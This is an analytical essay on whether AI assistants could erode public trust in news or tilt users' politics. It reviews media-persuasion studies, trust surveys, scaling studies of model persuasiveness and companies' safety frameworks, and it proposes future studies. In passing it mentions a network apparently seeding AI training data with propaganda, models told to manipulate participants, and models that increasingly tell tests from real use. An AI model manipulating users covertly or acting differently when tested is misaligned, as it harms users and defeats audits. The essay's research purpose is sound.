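If people get their news through an AI assistant, whoever controls the assistant decides which reports they see and how reliable each one sounds. People who don't own the assistant can sometimes control this too. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. They infer that purpose from how the sites look and do not measure how often assistants repeat the material.

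To produce Scenario C, an assistant would need to become the main source of news for most adults, persuade them to distrust the alternatives, and keep them as users while doing so. The first condition is still far off in most places. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the rate is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Using AI is a much weaker condition than relying on it for news.

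Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant can turn its users against newspapers or official statistics. The eight-week stealth experiment covered only one economic policy and found little effect even on that. A successful campaign might also differ from Scenario C. Teaching users to doubt *every* source would teach them to doubt the assistant too, so a sensible owner would want them to trust only the assistant. Those users would still respond to what they believed was evidence, but one company or government would choose what they were shown. This danger should be judged separately from a general loss of trust.

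### What dominant media have done to their audiences

Radio and television offer some guide to what an assistant with few rivals could achieve. Researchers have found places where whether people received a channel depended on something unrelated to their politics, such as a hill that blocked the signal. Comparing people who received the channel with those just outside its range is called a natural experiment, because circumstances divided them roughly at random.

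Economists often report the results as a persuasion rate, which estimates how many people changed their behaviour among those who received the message and would not have acted that way anyway. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow use this formula in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (2010):

*Persuasion rate = difference in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure ÷ share not already persuaded*

Suppose a party wins 44% of the vote in towns that receive a channel and 42% elsewhere, and 20% of people in the towns with the channel watch it. Dividing the two-point difference by 20% gives 10%. Without the channel, 58% of people would not have voted for the party, so dividing again by 0.58 gives a persuasion rate of about 17%. The channel persuaded roughly one in six viewers who would not otherwise have voted for the party, but changed the votes of only two in a hundred voters overall.

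Fox News, the conservative American channel, spread unevenly across cable systems in the late 1990s. DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared more than 9,000 towns in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. This implies that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers. The range is wide because it depends on who counts as a viewer. If fewer people count, a larger share of them must have been persuaded to explain the same votes.

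Russia in 1999 was closer to a monopoly. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put NTV's persuasion rate at about 8% and Fox's at about 12%, so NTV was no more persuasive per viewer. It had a far larger effect on the result mainly because many more people watched it.

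The Russian case offers evidence both for and against Scenario C. Voters who had only pro-government television supported the government much more, so controlling almost every channel can have a large effect. But one credible alternative was enough to sway many of them, so they had not stopped responding to news. An assistant's owner would have to keep such alternatives away from users, or convince users in advance not to believe them.

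One-sided media also move people in different directions. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas found in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018) that, in parts of Ukraine where households could receive Russian television from across the border, it increased support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the 2014 elections. The effect was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia, while some with strong pro-Western views moved the other way. An AI assistant might avoid that backlash by telling each user something different, which a broadcaster can't do. But the result gives no reason to expect a whole population to respond the same way.

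Only one of these cases used true random assignment, and it also measured a judgment about a source. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, Fox's more liberal rival. They report in *The manifold effects of partisan media on viewers' beliefs and attitudes* (2022) that these viewers had changed several of their beliefs about the pandemic and about Joe Biden's supporters after a month. The viewers were also less likely to think that Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something bad. Most of the changes faded once the payments stopped and the viewers returned to Fox. A new source can therefore lower trust in an old one, at least briefly, but in this case it did so by supplying information the old one had left out.

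The most serious case is Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators. More of the extra militia violence came from violence spreading to neighbouring villages than from the broadcasts' direct effect where people could hear them. A persuasion rate is a poor measure in such a case because it assumes that people who didn't receive the message were unaffected.

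The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, argued in 2007 that radio had played only a marginal role and that pressure from other people mattered more. Influence spreading between villages could reconcile the two accounts, since a man recruited by a neighbour may never have heard the broadcast that moved the neighbour. Either way, RTLM operated during a war and alongside officials and militias who organised the killing. It shows how much harm propaganda and armed force can do together, but is much weaker evidence of what an AI assistant could do in a country at peace.

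These studies measured votes, opinions and violence. They can indicate how much a dominant source might influence people, but none measured whether people had stopped believing evidence in general, so they are a poor basis for predicting that people would stop updating their beliefs.

### Falling trust in surveys and its possible causes

Pollsters ask people directly whether they trust the news. In September 2025, Gallup found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, down from 31% a year earlier and the lowest figure it had recorded. Across the 48 countries and territories in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, by contrast, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years.

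People seem fairly willing to trust AI answers. In another 2025 Reuters Institute survey, covering six countries, about half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in search results said they trusted them. This doesn't show that people trust AI more than journalism, because the surveys had different respondents and questions, and search answers may not be about news. Only 7% of respondents in the *Digital News Report* used chatbots for news each week.

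Gallup's measure of Americans' trust in the media fell from around 70% in the 1970s to 32% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared, so the rise of chatbots can't explain that drop. In 2025, 51% of Democrats trusted the media, compared with 8% of Republicans. Years of attacks on the press by Republican leaders could explain that gap more easily than AI, which reaches supporters of both parties.

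Distrust of newspapers could also lead people to use chatbots, rather than result from using them. The stable international figure doesn't prove that AI is harmless either, since something else might have raised trust while AI lowered it. To identify a cause, researchers need a comparison group. For example, if a search engine introduced AI answers in some regions months before others, they could check whether trust fell earlier in those regions.

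Even if AI caused a fall in trust, that fall would be consistent with several outcomes besides Scenario C. People asked about "the media" may think of outlets they dislike while still believing the ones they use. In the German experiment, readers in the control group rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.91 out of 3 and in TikTok at 0.26. Averaging such ratings would hide these readers' strong views about whom to believe.

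### Which links have been measured

| Link in Scenario C | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing many fakes lowers trust in news | Measured immediately, at doses far above ordinary life | Altay and colleagues |
| The fall in trust lasts for years | Assumed | Campante and colleagues found no lasting effect on concern about misinformation |
| People abandon reliable sources as a result | Assumed; subscribers did the opposite | Campante and colleagues |
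| False cries of "fake" weaken belief in a true report | Measured for written reports, with mixed results | Schiff and colleagues |
| Those cries reduce trust in all media | Tested for single claims and not found; assumed for repeated ones | Schiff and colleagues; Grohmann and colleagues |
| Swarms create false agreement that changes minds and then destroys trust | Assumed | Schroeder and colleagues give an argument without a test |
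| A dominant source changes votes | Measured for television | Natural experiments in the United States, Russia and Ukraine |
| An assistant turns its users against other sources | Assumed | CNN lowered Fox viewers' opinion of Fox for a time |
| Most adults stop updating on evidence of any kind | Assumed | Persuasion experiments show people still responding to new claims |

Researchers could begin to fill the last row with a month-long experiment. They would randomly assign a few thousand volunteers to news feeds in which 1%, 10% or 50% of the items were fake, or to an assistant that cast doubt on every newspaper it cited. A month after the experiment ended, they would show all the volunteers true and false reports on unfamiliar subjects. Volunteers who had become more careful would resist the false reports and still believe the true ones, while those who had moved towards Scenario C would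 ignore both. The experiment could miss what happens when everyone starts doubting the news at once, because the volunteers' friends and colleagues would still believe it.

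## Deciding what to conclude when evidence is missing and models are improving

Many links in the three scenarios are still assumptions, and experiments to test them would take months or years. Meanwhile, governments and AI companies have to decide how seriously to take the danger. They might dismiss a real threat because nobody has measured it, or treat an untested scenario as a forecast.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi worries more about missing a real threat than about raising a false alarm, and thinks it is doomed to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". The remark is mainly about AI systems that act on their own, but it applies to persuasion too, since a new technique has no track record. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who judged that fears about AI in the 2024 elections had been overblown, put more weight on the risk of false alarms. False alarms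 also do harm. At the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a short quiz about AI fakes slightly lowered readers' trust in every outlet, including reliable ones.

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues think the risk of manipulation could rise sharply as training improves and users come to depend on AI, or could level off because persuasion is harder outside the laboratory. They found mixed real-world evidence. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, but one study estimated that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. Their review covered research published before December 2025, so it could not include the contest with champion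 debaters or Kalla's eight-week experiment.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

A study that finds no effect is evidence against one only to the extent that it would have detected a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot is shifting its users' views. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm finds nothing. The regulator's estimate should fall to about 8%. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a shift, the estimate should fall only to about 29%. Comparing election results with polls is a weak test, like this second study.

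A regulator can also prepare for a scenario without believing it. A precaution is worth its cost if

*probability of the harm × damage the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution*

If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage, it is worth taking if the damage has more than a 2% chance of happening without it. Warning people that chatbots may argue only one side is cheap, so weak evidence could justify it. Stopping chatbots from discussing politics would need much stronger evidence, because limits on manipulation can also restrict useful teaching and emotional support, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

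This rule is easy to abuse, because someone who has no idea of the probability can pick one that gives the answer they want. It also leaves out the option of waiting for a study to finish, which is less risky when the damage can be undone. Most of the opinion change from a single conversation fades within months, but a country can't easily rerun an election.

### Whether AI has to be worse than existing methods

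Sceptics often demand proof that AI adds to the danger already posed by advertising, canvassers and human propagandists. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a version of this standard, counting only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI towards its misuse thresholds.

The demand is reasonable, but the answer depends on what the AI replaces. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot raised support for lower tuition by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement raised it by 19.1. With those effects, a campaign that replaced the advertisement with the chatbot would gain 1.2 points per person, while one that used the chatbot to talk to people who would never have seen the advertisement would gain the full 20.3. For Scenario B, the fair comparison is with what the owner of a newspaper or search engine can already do, and no experiment seems to have tested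 that.

When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it also considers what other companies offer. If their models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge the added risk to be low. That reasoning can be correct for each release and still understate the risk from all the releases together. Ten companies could each say truthfully that their own model adds little risk, even though together they have made persuasive AI widely available.

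OpenAI has a stricter test, which treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring the danger to be measurable prevents thresholds that nobody could check. But it also excludes even severe dangers if nobody has learned to measure them, so a lack of research becomes a reason not to act.

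### How far results extend to larger models

Even a well-measured effect can go out of date, because companies release new models every few months. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their views on one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Some first read a message of about 200 words, either one written by a person or one of 720 written by 24 AI models. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The companies behind the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion.

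A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns, and Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. The smallest models may have been less persuasive mainly because they wrote incoherently or went off topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The adjustment can't prove the explanation, because something else that improves with size could be responsible. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence.

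The gains predicted for future models depend on which curve is fitted to these data. The best-fitting curve flattens, so multiplying the assumed 300 billion parameters by ten would add less than one point, and multiplying them by a hundred would add 1.25. A power law flattens less and predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points. The two curves were almost equally accurate when the researchers used them to predict the results of models they had left out, with average errors of 1.40 and 1.51.

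Experiments with conversations suggest steadier growth. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much computation were 1.6 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1). The two studies' estimates are closer than they seem, because one measures scale by computation and the other by parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. At the conversation study's rate, that step would add 3.2 points, while the message study's preregistered trend gives 2.9 points for ten times the parameters. The studies differ mainly on whether the gains shrink as models grow.

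Size is a poor guide to how persuasive a commercial model is. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, ten times the computation was associated with a gain of only 0.3 points, and the true figure could be anywhere from −1.2 to 1.9. Later training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Tests of newer models show no obvious leap in persuasiveness. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 Terra the instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. The model moved unwarned participants by 12.6 points, compared with 10.6 in the earlier study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked issues on which earlier persuasion effects were strong, which would raise the figure, but limited conversations to six turns instead of ten, which would lower it.

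A finding can safely be extended only to the same kind of contact and the same outcome. A curve for 200-word messages can't show the limit of what conversations can do, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gives a reason not to infer a trend in behaviour from a trend in opinions. The curves that fit the data should also give similar forecasts for the model size in question. Doubling a model's size adds less than one point on either the flattening curve or the registered trend, so a forecast for the next model up is fairly safe. A hundredfold increase could add anything from about one point to nearly six, which is too wide a range to settle whether a scenario is plausible. None of these curves can predict the effect of something new in kind, such as an assistant that has known its user for ten years.

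### More persuasive models and more users

Persuasiveness has a ceiling, because nobody can be persuaded beyond complete agreement, and the practical limit is probably much lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages from models without special training in persuasion. For conversations, they cite theories that persuadability has hard psychological limits, but nobody has found them. If the limit were 20 points, a perfect persuader would be only about one and a half times as effective per person as the AI that beat the debaters.

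AI's reach has been growing much faster than its persuasiveness. According to Bengio and colleagues, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year. By contrast, ten times the training computation would raise a 12-point persuasive effect by only about 13%. Most ChatGPT users rarely discuss politics with it, and their number can't grow forever, but the time they spend with an assistant could keep increasing after their number stops growing.

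More use could also increase AI's effect on each person, even if its arguments don't improve. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find AI more persuasive when they talk to it for longer and in more personal ways. Ten-minute experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot would miss most of that effect, so a flat trend in such experiments is only partly reassuring.

### What developers and regulators accept as evidence

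AI companies publish frameworks defining which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of April 2026, the latest version on its website as of July 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially".

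It has published more about its tests. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants got material without AI, some talked to a chatbot explicitly told to manipulate them, and others talked to one that steered them without such instructions. Researchers then measured participants' opinions and choices, such as those they made in a simulated investment. The AI was least effective on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another. King warns that people's behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict what they would do in the real world.

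The paper behind those tests, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), separates how well a model changes minds from how often it uses manipulative tactics. A model could use many such tactics and convince nobody. Models also differ in whether they will try to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request to persuade, even on subjects such as radicalisation, while recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused on extreme topics. The newsletter frontierrisk objects in its article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

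OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion as one of four major risks. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three and left persuasion out. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. thezvi objected that persuasion was missing even from the list of risks that OpenAI wanted to research further. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model might reach its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

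The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than either company by referring to large populations in its definition of harmful manipulation. Providers that sign the Code must assess this risk, but each writes its own framework for deciding when the risk becomes unacceptable, so there is no common test. Other developers have also begun to assess manipulation, including xAI in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

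These approaches deal unevenly with reach, durability and opposition. OpenAI's investigators record how many people saw a covert campaign, but only after the event and only for campaigns they catch. Google DeepMind considers how widely it will release a model when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. Its published test design measures people just before and after a conversation, so it can't show how long a change lasts. The company also advises against very costly security for manipulative models, partly because society can defend itself against their misuse. This assumes that opposition will help, which may be right but is untested.

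### Studies that would change the judgement

Three kinds of study could replace the most important assumptions with measurements. If people don't agree beforehand on what would count as a positive or negative result, they can explain away almost any finding.

| Study | Result that would strengthen the case | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A year with a tilted assistant | Support among users rises by five points or more, and most of the gain remains three months later | The top of the margin of error is below one point |
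| An AI campaign on one side or both sides, by town | A campaign keeps at least half of its unopposed gain when a rival responds | The gains cancel, even when one side spends more |
| Repeated audits of public chatbots | After an update, users' views shift one way on an issue that matters to the owner | Views shift no more than they do with rival chatbots |

The first study would extend Kalla's experiment from eight weeks to a year, using an assistant that people already rely on. One group would get the ordinary version and another a version that favoured the same side of a policy for everyone, so researchers could measure the net gain in support. A third group's assistant would bring up the policy unprompted. The four-week experiment in *Talk2AI* (2026) compared four models but had no group without persuasion.

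Such a study would be expensive. Detecting a one-point effect would take 14,000 people per group, so researchers would have to recruit 42,000 per group if only a third stayed. Paying each recruit $50 would cost $6.3 million for the three groups.

The model would also be out of date by the time the results came in. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning some participants in every new experiment to the same old model, on the same issues. The difference in persuasive effect between the old model and the newest one would show how fast persuasiveness was growing, which comparisons between separate studies can't do reliably. Researchers would need an old model they can keep on their own computers, because companies withdraw commercial models.

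For the two-sided contest, researchers would randomise whole towns before a local referendum. Some towns would get an AI campaign on one side, some would get both campaigns and some would get neither. This would capture what happens when persuaded people talk to their neighbours, which experiments on individuals miss. But people in the same town tend to think alike, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

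*1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × correlation between people in the same town*

With 500 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the study would need about six times as many participants as one that randomised individuals.

Audits measure how public chatbots affect opinions when they haven't been instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six widely used models, either about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, which survey a representative group of citizens before and after they read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue. After the policy conversations, average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. However, the polls had brought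 people's views closer together, while the chatbot conversations may have moved them slightly further apart.

That result is fairly reassuring about these models' average influence on people, but the same test would be a poor way to catch the owner in Scenario B. A tilt on one policy would affect one proposal in 65 and hardly change the overall match. Auditors would have to examine each issue separately and repeat the test after every update. They would also need to keep the chatbot or its owner from recognising the test, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT before the midterms partly avoided this problem by using volunteers' own accounts.

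Studying covert persuasion also raises an ethical problem that more funding can't solve. Participants can't fully consent unless they know which policy the assistant is promoting, but telling them means the persuasion is no longer covert. Researchers can ask for consent to possible influence on an unnamed subject, choose a policy that isn't due for a vote, and tell participants the truth afterwards. But the consent form may make people wary, and their opinions may be easier to change on an unimportant policy than on one they care about. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to run ethical tests on deeply held personal beliefs.

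The town experiment could change the result of a real vote. Assigning equal numbers of towns to each side would keep either side from gaining on average, but the experiment could still change the result in a town where the vote is close. Both campaigns, and probably the local authorities, would have to agree to it, and researchers might have to use a non-binding vote instead.

AI companies could run the largest experiments most cheaply, but they have the least reason to publish a finding that their product can shift its users' politics. A regulator could require the companies to give outside researchers access. The researchers would choose the issues, register the analysis in advance and publish the result whatever it was.
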